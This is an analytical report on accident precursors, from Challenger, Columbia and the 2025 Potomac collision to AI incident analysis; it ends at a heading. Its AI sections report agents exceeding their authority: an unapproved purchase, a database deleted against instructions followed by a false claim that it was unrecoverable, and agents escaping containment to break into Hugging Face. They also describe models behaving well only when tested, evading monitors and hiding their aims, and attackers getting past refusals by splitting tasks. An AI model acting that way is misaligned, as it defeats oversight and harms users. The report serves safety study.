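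Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000), who did use deaths, compared major US airlines over several years of the 1990s. Contrary to what Heinrich would have expected, airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower death risks for their passengers. This doesn't show that incidents make flying safer, because a few crashes determined which airlines had high death risks, and a careful airline may record more incidents because its staff report them. Still, a regulator who ranked airlines by incident counts in those years would probably have worried most about airlines with lower death risks.

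Together, these studies give moderate support to predicting accidents by counting the minor events that can lead to them, provided the counts come from one kind of operation and the events are recorded consistently. They give little support to comparing organizations by their total number of reports.

### Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one behind it sealed each joint against hot gas. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, urged NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and cold rubber might not seal. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. A joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

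The O-rings in the shuttle's boosters had a long record of damage. The design allowed for no erosion, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of a ring 0.28 inches thick. Engineers cut deeper notches into test rings, found that they still sealed, and treated the difference between the notches and the observed erosion as a safety margin. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, gas blew past primary rings and left soot behind them. That summer NASA formally barred further launches until the problem was resolved, then waived the ban for every flight.

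Before the Challenger accident, engineers had examined the boosters from 23 flights. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that the damage to them was closely related to temperature.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage to these joints' O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 250. But the discussion on the eve of the launch centered on flights with damage. These included the coldest flight, at 53°F, and one of the warmest, at 75°F, so managers saw no clear pattern. Nobody had compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones, nearly all of which were warm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, and several colleagues later argued that critics underestimated how much of this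 temperature data the engineers lacked that evening.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) worked out what the 23 flights implied. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how a probability changes with another quantity. For a primary ring at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit:

P(damage) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1156t − 5.085))

Dalal and colleagues estimated that each primary O-ring had a 3% chance of damage at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger. At 31°F, they expected damage to about five of the six primary rings in these joints. A damaged primary ring does not by itself destroy the shuttle, so they followed the remaining steps, as an event tree would: gas passes the primary ring, erodes the secondary ring, and the secondary ring fails. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F,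 compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

The 13% is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer, so the estimate assumes that the curve holds far outside the data, as the statistician Michael Lavine pointed out in 1991. Earlier flights also provided very little data on the last steps of the path, and Dalal and colleagues knew which variable to study because the accident had already happened. But NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission. Even if the 13% estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still exceed the managers' figure.

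The data on Challenger's O-rings existed before the launch, but nobody had done the analysis, although a table of 23 rows would have been enough for most of it. Engineers had recommended against launching even without a regression, but the launch went ahead.

### Columbia

Foam insulation broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank from the first flight onward. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The piece that destroyed Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near one of the struts that attached the shuttle to the tank. Investigators identified six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same place. Nobody had noticed two of these losses until the investigators asked NASA to re-examine old photographs.

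Debris chipped the shuttle's heat-shield tiles on every flight, and technicians repaired them before the next one, so NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters and dented it. Managers asked for an analysis but did not class the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. They allowed two more launches before the analysis was due, the second of which was Columbia's last.

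On January 16, 2003, foam weighing about 1.7 pounds hit the front edge of Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and tried to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, killing its crew of seven. That summer investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

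Engineers knew from earlier foam losses how often the initiating event occurred, but had little evidence of how likely it was to end in disaster. If six bipod pieces come off and no shuttle is lost, the 95% upper limit on the chance of losing the shuttle each time is 39%. A better estimate required evidence about the barrier, here the strength of the carbon panels on the wing's edge. Paté-Cornell's 1990 risk model covered the tiles but not these panels, and NASA ran the decisive impact test only after the accident. Engineers lacked this analysis for years, and in the last two weeks they also lacked data on the damage because managers had turned down the chance to look.

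### The collision at Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reviewed records of earlier close encounters. Its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) shows how much the number of close encounters recorded depends on who counts them.

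| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | Encounters of any kind | None |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 8 a year |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 18 a year |
| Onboard collision alarms | Orders to climb or descend, for any traffic | 15 a month |
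| Radar | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

The radar figure comes from 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024, which included 15,214 such encounters. In 85 of them, or about one in 11,000 operations, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. (The NTSB's table gives this share as 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.) Nearly all the encounters involved an arriving airplane. Many were probably legal, since controllers could let a helicopter pilot keep clear of an airplane by sight.

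The most obvious precursor measure, the rate of cockpit collision alarms, would have made Reagan National Airport look safer than average before the midair collision near it in January 2025. Between 2020 and early 2025, airplanes near the airport received 13.9 alarms ordering a climb or descent per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. But the onboard system does not give these orders to a descending airplane below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms, and the helicopter route ran under the approach path at no more than 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the Potomac's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The alarm rate was low partly because the system did not issue these alarms where the two paths crossed.

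The FAA also had software that picked out risky encounters from radar data. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers judged these mainly by whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none as a near midair collision. The FAA could also have learned from radar that helicopters often flew too high. Of 523 flights along the part of the route where the collision happened, 260 went above the altitude limit at least once. The FAA had not used its radar data to track this, the Army had no program that would have recorded it, and the airline couldn't see the radar data.

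To estimate from these counts how often a collision would happen, an analyst would have needed to know the chance that an encounter ends in one. If that chance were one in 1,000 for the 85 closest encounters, the airport could expect a collision about every 38 years, and if it were one in 100, about every four years. The 39 months without a collision were too short a period to show which figure was closer. To estimate the chance, an analyst would have had to model how well pilots see each other at night, how often helicopters fly too high and how often controllers miss a conflict. The NTSB found no sign that the FAA routinely used its data to assess this risk. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that early and later estimates of the number of close encounters had conflicted, and that there was no standard definition of a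 close encounter.

Even without such a model, people who worked at the airport had identified the hazard. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, tower controllers formed a working group. The group proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route and asked for the danger spots to be marked on pilots' charts. Higher levels of the FAA did not adopt the route change, and group members recalled getting little explanation. The FAA rejected the chart request because its charting rules used "hotspots" only for places on the ground. It removed that part of the route six weeks after the collision.

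Data, analysis and action were all deficient here, but the failure to act probably mattered most. Controllers had learned what to change from one well-understood near miss twelve years earlier. Better counts of close encounters might have helped them win the argument for that change, and the NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

### Accidents with few precursors

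Some accidents have far fewer precursors to count. Before March 2011, no large tsunami had reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant in its 40 years of operation. If such a wave comes on average once in 1,000 years, the probability of seeing none in 40 years is 96%. A rare wave that disables everything at once is not preceded by a series of milder events at the same plant.

Some operating events had still pointed to the risk of flooding. In 1991 seawater from a corroded pipe flooded a generator room at Daiichi. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps. An analyst at Daiichi who generalized from these events, as NASA's later method required, could have asked what a larger flood would do to generators in a basement. But the main evidence came from geology and calculation. In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's owner, calculated that an offshore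 earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 meters to the site, which it had prepared for a wave of 5.7 meters. The company asked for more study and had not built new defenses when a wave of about the calculated height arrived. It failed to act on the evidence it had, but a precursor program that relied only on operating events would have missed the strongest reason to act.

A new design can also fail before it has built up a record. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because flight-control software, relying on a single faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. One precursor came the day before the first crash, when a different crew met the same fault in the same airplane and landed safely. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 airplanes. According to a congressional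 investigation, they assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

The second crash came less than five months after the first. With about 350 of the airplanes in service, the FAA's figure implied only a 1% or 2% chance of another crash so soon. This may have been very bad luck, but more likely crews were worse at handling the fault than the analysts had assumed. The two sets of scores for the Browns Ferry fire had also differed because of a judgment about how well people would respond.

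### Why survival looks like safety

In most of these cases, people had seen the event before and nothing bad had followed. Robin Dillon, one of the researchers in the Coast Guard study, and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested how people react to that experience. They asked students and people from NASA and the space industry to judge a fictional manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that the spacecraft was lost, and others that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the sun. Participants judged the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as favorably as the one whose mission succeeded, and much more favorably than the one whose spacecraft was lost, although all three had made the same decisions.

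In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm that had a known probability of breaking its wheels. Those who also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt less at risk, even though the stated probability was the same.

The response to a near miss depends partly on how obvious the danger was. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) later found that people who had escaped earlier hurricanes were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. The pattern changed when the story included a sign of how close the harm had come, such as a tree that fell on a neighbor's car. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found something similar among US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which improved after accidents and after near misses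 with an obvious danger, but not after other near misses. A high precursor score might also make the danger visible, though the experiments used stories, not scores.

A short record without accidents justifies little confidence in safety. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which rules out only loss rates above about 12% per flight, at 95% confidence. All of those flights also launched in warmer weather than Challenger's last flight.

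The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) went through NASA's documents on the O-rings and concluded that the engineers and managers had neither broken rules nor knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time they found damage, they investigated, explained it and set a limit on how much was acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they explained that too and extended the limit. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from the original standard becomes normal because it keeps recurring without disaster. The people involved have trouble noticing the process because they base each decision on the previous one. One defense is to write down, before the next event, what result would show that the explanation was wrong.

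### Normalization of deviance in AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They compare Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and identify four mechanisms:

- production pressure, which leaves people who urge caution to prove that a launch is unsafe;
- false assurance from earlier successes;
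- structural secrecy, in which the division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act on them;
- the erosion of independent oversight.

Barkett and colleagues find signs of all four in AI companies. Developers compete to release models, and they treat one model's uneventful release as an argument for releasing the next. Safety researchers have resigned and complained publicly that products took priority. The companies also write, run and enforce most of the tests that are supposed to constrain them, which Barkett and colleagues liken to Boeing employees certifying Boeing's airplanes on the FAA's behalf. They mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They recommend, among other things, safety teams that can halt a release, confidential incident reporting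 modeled on aviation's, and a rule that each new generation of systems needs its own evidence of safety.

Their paper argues by analogy and includes no new data. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented the failures well, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Commissions of inquiry don't investigate organizations that normalized odd behavior and never had an accident, so nobody knows how many there are. The same problem affects every case in which investigators find precursors after a disaster.

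Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Engineers can measure how deeply gas has eroded an O-ring, but they often cannot tell whether an AI system's strange output is an anomaly at all. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Resignations or revised safety policies could be signs of drift, or of organizations learning under difficult conditions.

They propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new safety information emerges; if they are normalizing deviance, the policies should become more permissive after competitors' moves. Researchers could test this on published policies, but policy changes are few, and a company may learn of a new danger and a rival's release in the same month. A more direct test would use a list of anomalies that a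 company recorded when they happened, the limit it had set beforehand, and what it did when a later event exceeded that limit. Vaughan had that kind of record in NASA's files on the O-rings.

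## What makes an AI event a valid precursor

A company that tracks AI anomalies has to decide which ones are evidence about the risk of a serious accident. Existing definitions are too broad to settle this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people, property, rights, the environment or critical infrastructure. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the OECD also defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Almost any malfunction could plausibly lead to some harm, so estimating the risk of a particular accident requires a narrower definition.

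The nuclear, space and aviation programs have rules for deciding which events count as precursors, though none were written for AI. This report combines those rules into the six tests below, which no regulator has adopted.

1. Someone has named the end state.
2. The event lies on a causal path to that end state.
3. Analysts can identify the barriers that remained.
4. The evidence sets at least a rough limit on the conditional accident probability.
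5. Someone knows the exposure.
6. The system that failed resembles the system whose risk is in question.

Reactor events usually pass all six tests because the NRC's precursor program has one end state and a model of every plant, and the agency knows how long each reactor has run. Few AI events pass them all, as five well-documented cases show.

In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000.

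Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million.

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him to confirm the purchase, although OpenAI had designed it to ask.

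In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

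### Which accident the event warns of

An event can be a precursor to one accident and irrelevant to another. In the table, "partly" means the event shares a step with some path to the accident, but several other things would have to go wrong.

| Event | Court ruling rests on invented law | Fraud bankrupts a company | Company loses its data for good | Cyberattack blacks out a region | People permanently lose control of an AI system |
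|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False legal citation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Deepfake video call | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Unapproved purchase | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Deleted database | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| State-backed intrusion | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |

The Claude intrusion is the most alarming of the five, but it is weak evidence about losing control of AI because the model was working for the people who directed it. The egg purchase did almost no harm, but an agent that skips a confirmation before spending money might also skip one before deleting files. OpenAI's agents went much further beyond what they were authorized to do when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

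Arup's loss was an accident, but it can also be a precursor to a worse one. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) gives the example of the submarine USS Squalus, which sank when its hull flooded. Rescuers saved about half the crew. The investigators paid too little attention to what had limited the losses, such as the depth of the water, and the USS Thresher later sank with everyone aboard. Similarly, something limited Arup's loss to $25 million. There may have been a cap on the payments one employee could approve, or the thieves may not have tried to take more. Arup said that its finances remained stable and that nobody had compromised its internal systems, so the fraud provides little evidence about intrusions.

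Whether an event is a precursor also depends on how the end state is defined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two definitions of losing control of AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Lemkin could not reliably direct Replit's agent when it deleted his database, so under the European wording the event might count as a brief loss of control, and therefore as an accident rather than a precursor. Under the report's wording it was at most a mild precursor, because he could still turn the agent off.

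### Finding a path

According to Corcoran, a precursor stops short of the accident because a mitigating factor worked, because an exacerbating factor was missing, or both. Lemkin's data survived because he could restore an earlier copy. Fowler lost only $31 in the egg purchase because he had asked for eggs, not because a safeguard limited the damage.

For false citations, the path is easy to confirm because one case has gone further along it. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on cases that did not exist. A lawyer, the other side and the judge had all failed to catch the invented cases, so the appeal was the only check left.

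An intrusion is also fairly easy to place on a path to harm, because security analysts share a catalog of attackers' steps called MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that no such catalog exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Anyone who claims that the Replit deletion lies on a path to losing control of AI therefore has to define that path first, and other analysts may reject it.

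Drawing a path from an event to an accident also requires knowing what caused the event. In the Replit case, the agent wrote that it had panicked, but this generated explanation may have nothing to do with why it ran the command. NASA's teams did not generalize from a shuttle anomaly until they knew its physical cause. An AI developer could apply the same rule by examining logs, permissions and repeated trials instead of the agent's explanation.

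### Remaining barriers and limits on the probability

In the Claude intrusion, the attackers got past the model's training to refuse harmful requests by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as employees of a security firm. The targets' defenses and Anthropic's monitoring remained as barriers. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers. These errors were an unplanned barrier that a more accurate model would remove.

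The circumstances of an event can matter as much as the barriers. In March 1997 the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts lost outside power while its electrical system was arranged in an unusually vulnerable way. The NRC (1998) gave the event a score below one in a million, largely because the reactor was already cold and its fuel was producing little heat. But the agency put it on a separate list of "interesting events" with unusual failure modes. AI companies could use such a list for events like the egg purchase, in which an important safeguard failed but the outcome was trivial.

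An analyst can sometimes put an upper limit on the conditional accident probability without estimating it exactly. Suppose an agent's destructive command causes a permanent loss only if a permission check, a human reviewer and a backup system all fail, and their failure probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. If they fail independently, the probability of a loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.001. If the other two always fail when the backup does, it is 0.05. It can't be higher, because the three can't all fail more often than the most reliable one does.

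With AI, the true value could well be near the top of such a range. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that the steps on a path are independent, which is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modeling every such link takes a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs and ten parameters have 45. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, when there is little historical data. A band of 0.001 to 0.05 is still informative when choosing between ignoring an event and stopping a product.

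An upper limit on the chance that an event causes an accident is meaningless without a path from the event to the accident. If chatbots have invented 300 citations and no blackout has followed, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the chance that an invented citation causes a blackout. The arithmetic is correct, but analysts should not add 1% to the risk of a blackout each time a chatbot invents a citation.

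### Exposure and likeness

Exposure is easiest to measure for agents, as long as the developers cooperate. OpenAI can count the purchases its agent has made, and Replit can count how many of its agents could write to live databases. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with chatbots, or how many deepfake calls failed because an employee hung up. Anthropic can count the campaigns it detects on its own service, but the same attackers may also use other companies' models.

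The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on press reports, has a strict test for whether two events are alike. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call an event a variant of a known incident if it has the same causes, does similar harm and involves the same AI systems. They wanted to spare the database's editors from handling thousands of nearly identical outputs separately. Requiring the same system is too strict for a risk estimate, because companies replace their models every few months and would have to discard most of their incident history.

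It makes more sense to compare the parts that failed. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, not only the underlying model. Replit's agent could write to live data while Lemkin was still developing software, and the company responded by separating development databases from live ones. The deletion is therefore good evidence about any product that still gives agents such access, whichever model it uses, but poor evidence about Replit's product after the change. For the Arup fraud, the relevant comparison is between companies' payment procedures, and it hardly matters which program generated the faces.

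Incidents involving an older model can overstate or understate the risk from a newer one. The newer model may invent fewer legal cases, so past citation errors would overstate its risk. It may also invent fewer passwords, so the Claude intrusion would understate what attackers could do with it.

An event that fails one test can still reveal a new type of failure if it has a path and a known mechanism, even if nobody knows the exposure. Estimating accident frequency requires an event that passes all six tests. Of the five events, the Replit deletion comes closest to passing them all, if the end state is defined as permanent data loss and Replit shares its usage figures. The Arup fraud falls short mainly because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

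### Incidents and weakened safeguards

The nuclear program's two kinds of precursor have rough equivalents in AI. An incident resembles an initiating event because the safeguards had to respond to it. A discovered weakness in a safeguard resembles a degraded condition.

Suppose a company's agents send 20 destructive commands a year to customers' live databases. A permission check blocks 99% of them, and backups recover the data in 95% of the remaining cases, so the expected number of permanent losses is 20 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.01 a year. Then a faulty update disables the permission check for 30 days. During that time the expected rate rises to 20 × 0.05, or one loss a year. The weakness therefore adds 0.99 × 30/365, or about 0.08, to the expected number of losses, even if no agent happens to send a destructive command that month. If an agent does send one, the incident has a conditional accident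 probability of 0.05, compared with 0.0005 if the check had been working.

McGregor and colleagues separate events from risks in a similar way. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The distinction comes from computer security, where a known flaw in server software is treated separately from the exposure of a particular server's private data. The AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints in the Palestinian territories, but its editors had not accepted them as incidents because they knew of no one who had been misidentified. Under the proposal, the editors could record these reports as issues. However, many issues are not degraded conditions, because a system can be dangerous as designed, with every safeguard working. An analyst therefore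 has to ask which safeguard, if any, was down and since when.

Weaknesses in AI safeguards differ from a broken generator in three ways. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, usually works on every copy of the model at once, while a broken generator affects only one plant. The jailbreak may also have worked since the model's release, in which case its duration starts then and not on the day a researcher found it. Finally, more people will try a jailbreak once they learn of it, whereas a broken generator does not make storms more frequent.

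### Accidents in which nothing broke

Some researchers reject the idea that accidents are chains of failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem in her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). A controller, such as a manager or an operator, sends commands to a process, receives feedback and relies on a mental picture of how the process works. An accident follows when this arrangement fails to keep the process within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

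The Avianca brief fits this description well. ChatGPT worked as its developers had trained it to, producing plausible text. The lawyer who used it wrongly thought of it as a kind of search engine that could not make up cases, as he told the court.

Barrett and colleagues apply Leveson's method to AI by asking how AI could make each part of the control loop fail. For example, the people in charge may underestimate what a model can do or not notice that its behavior changed after an update. They tried the method on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to scan chat messages for bomb threats. They also stress that control can weaken long before an accident, because organizations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong. In Leveson's view, investigators who address only the event that triggered an accident leave its organizational causes in place.

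Precursor analysts can accept much of Leveson's objection if they count conditions as well as events. A wrong belief about a tool is a condition with a beginning and an end, like a broken pump. The National Academy of Engineering committee also recognized underlying conditions, such as an organization's culture, that can affect the likelihood of an accident without belonging to any one scenario. But nobody can say how often a culture fails when needed, so the objection weakens the probabilities attached to precursors more than the search for them. For example, an analyst who scores the Avianca brief by asking how often a chatbot errs and how often a lawyer misses the error leaves out why the lawyer did not look.

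### Failures that nobody has listed

Event trees also require analysts to know roughly what can go wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and bound the failures of reactors and spacecraft, but not those of general-purpose AI systems operating in open-ended environments. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can create paths to failure that analysts haven't included in any diagram, for instance by finding an unexpected way to achieve its objective. Engineers also can't estimate an AI system's reliability from the failure rates of its components, as they can for a power grid, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known functions.

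This is a difference of degree, since event trees for reactors are also incomplete and precursors help fill in the missing branches. Some researchers have begun similar work on AI. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Mylius (2024) used language models to suggest causes from AI incident reports and arranged them in fault trees. Most work in this young field concerns causes rather than frequencies.

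Analysts can also start from the end state. An agent might try to delete a database for many reasons, but it always needs write permission, and the loss is permanent only if no usable backup exists. An analyst who records every time an agent gets past the permission check doesn't need to predict why it tried. Wisakanto and colleagues use a version of this approach, tracing paths backward from harms as well as forward from a system's capabilities.

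Precursor analysis works where the paths to an accident converge on a few barriers, as with databases, bank transfers and power stations. Gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as societies come to depend on AI, is an example of a harm it handles badly, because the paths don't converge and no single event would leave society one failure away from the end state.

### Barriers that face an opponent

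Generator failures are not timed to coincide with a broken pump, but a human attacker would look for that moment. In the popular "Swiss cheese" picture of safety, an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defense line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes this picture for assuming that the holes are random. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models describe one attack against one set of defenses, whereas attackers and defenders in a real intrusion may respond to each other for days or weeks.

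A safeguard is much more likely to fail when someone is trying to defeat it. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. If an ordinary user makes one such request by accident, it has a 1% chance of getting through. If attempts are independent, an attacker who rewords the request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and after 300 attempts the chance is 95%. The attacker also learns from each refusal, so the real chance is probably higher. The nuclear program offers little guidance here because it leaves out security-related events.

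The Bayesian calculation used earlier for reactors lowers a barrier's estimated failure probability each time the barrier works. That is reasonable for a pump, but people adapt, even without meaning any harm. A person who checks an AI system's work may relax after 50 correct answers, so the true chance of missing the next error rises while the estimate falls. AI systems may adapt too. Barrett and colleagues describe a model that recognizes when people are testing it and behaves well until it is unlikely to be caught. Such a model's clean record would be weak evidence of how it behaves unwatched.

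Analysts can partly allow for this by measuring what share of determined attackers' whole campaigns succeeded, rather than how many individual requests a filter stopped. They can credit a barrier only against methods it has faced, and assume that it fails once a way around it is public. They should also drop old evidence sooner than a nuclear analyst would. Defenders adapt as well, so some old incidents overstate today's risk. Anthropic, for example, banned the accounts behind the intrusion and improved its detection.

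These measures still leave attackers' intentions out of the estimate. How often a government will decide to black out a rival's cities depends on politics, so nobody can infer it from a few espionage cases. Past intrusions are better evidence of what would happen if a government tried.

Removing the opportunity for harm may be the more reliable defense. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI developers neglect designs that eliminate hazards and so reduce the need for barriers. For example, not giving an agent credentials for the live database protects the database even if the agent is inventive or its supervisor is tired.

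### Catastrophes without smaller versions

The precursor method does not work for an accident that has no partial versions. Corcoran thinks such accidents are rare, because detailed investigations usually find earlier events or conditions that contributed to the disaster. But he counts any situation with some of the ingredients of a disaster as a precursor, so investigators are almost certain to find one. He lists 18 precursors to the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, including "time, temperature, and stress", which every reactor has. After a disaster, investigators also know what to look for. Under the six tests, far fewer accidents would have had valid precursors.

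Some AI catastrophes might give little warning. A new model could be the first able to complete every step of a path that earlier models could not begin. Or a model might hide its aims until it could succeed. In either case, a long quiet period could precede the accident.

Parts of the path to an accident may still appear separately, as smaller floods did before the Fukushima tsunami. An agent might evade a monitor at one company, copy itself without permission at another, and do no serious harm at either. Less capable models may also try things and fail, and then people will notice. This requires models to try before they can succeed, and nobody knows how likely that is.

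How much a period without precursors should lower a risk estimate depends on the same unknown. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a system would cause a catastrophe if left in operation. If nine in ten systems that would cause a catastrophe also produce a visible precursor within a year, then a year without one lowers the estimate to about 1%. If only two in ten do, the estimate falls to about 8%. The nine-in-ten rate is plausible for deleted databases, since agents make such mistakes openly, but two in ten is the safer assumption for a model that conceals its behavior.

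## What AI incident reports record and leave out

Even a precursor that people notice cannot inform a risk estimate unless someone records it. For AI, the public record consists of a few databases compiled largely from news stories, and most legal duties to report begin only after an AI system has harmed someone. Developers have much more detailed logs, but outsiders rarely see them.

### How events enter the public databases

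The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. After two years, according to McGregor and colleagues, the database had more than 300 incidents drawn from over 2,000 reports, most of them by journalists. Incident numbers have since passed 1,000, and the database lists 233 incidents for 2024. One person compiled about half of all the reports. If that person stopped for a few months, the number of new incidents recorded would probably fall even if AI systems were failing just as often.

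According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses a machine-learning model to find incidents, mostly in news reports. The AIAAIC Repository covers controversies as well as incidents and accepts submissions from the public.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause and by type of harm, using seven broad domains and 24 narrower ones. Because the tracker adds no incidents of its own, a rise in fraud that appears in both sources is only one piece of evidence.

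The collections also differ on near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts a "near harm event", and the AIAAIC Repository accepts events that could have caused harm. The OECD classifies such events as hazards, not incidents.

In practice these definitions matter less than where the reports come from. A database that accepts near misses still receives only those that somebody thought worth publicizing. Operator's unapproved purchase of eggs became public because the customer wrote a newspaper column. An accountant in the same position would probably have complained to OpenAI or to nobody. News coverage also favors novelty, so it can shrink while an error becomes more common. The first lawyers to cite invented cases made headlines around the world, but the five-hundredth may get no coverage.

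Some failures are unlikely to reach any database because nobody notices them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes errors that look like ordinary work. For example, an AI system may cite real documents that do not support its conclusion, or store a false statement in its memory and later reuse it as established fact. There may be no single moment when anyone would think to file a report. The paper is an argument and does not estimate how common such failures are, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means the missing events differ in kind from the recorded ones.

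### What counts as one incident

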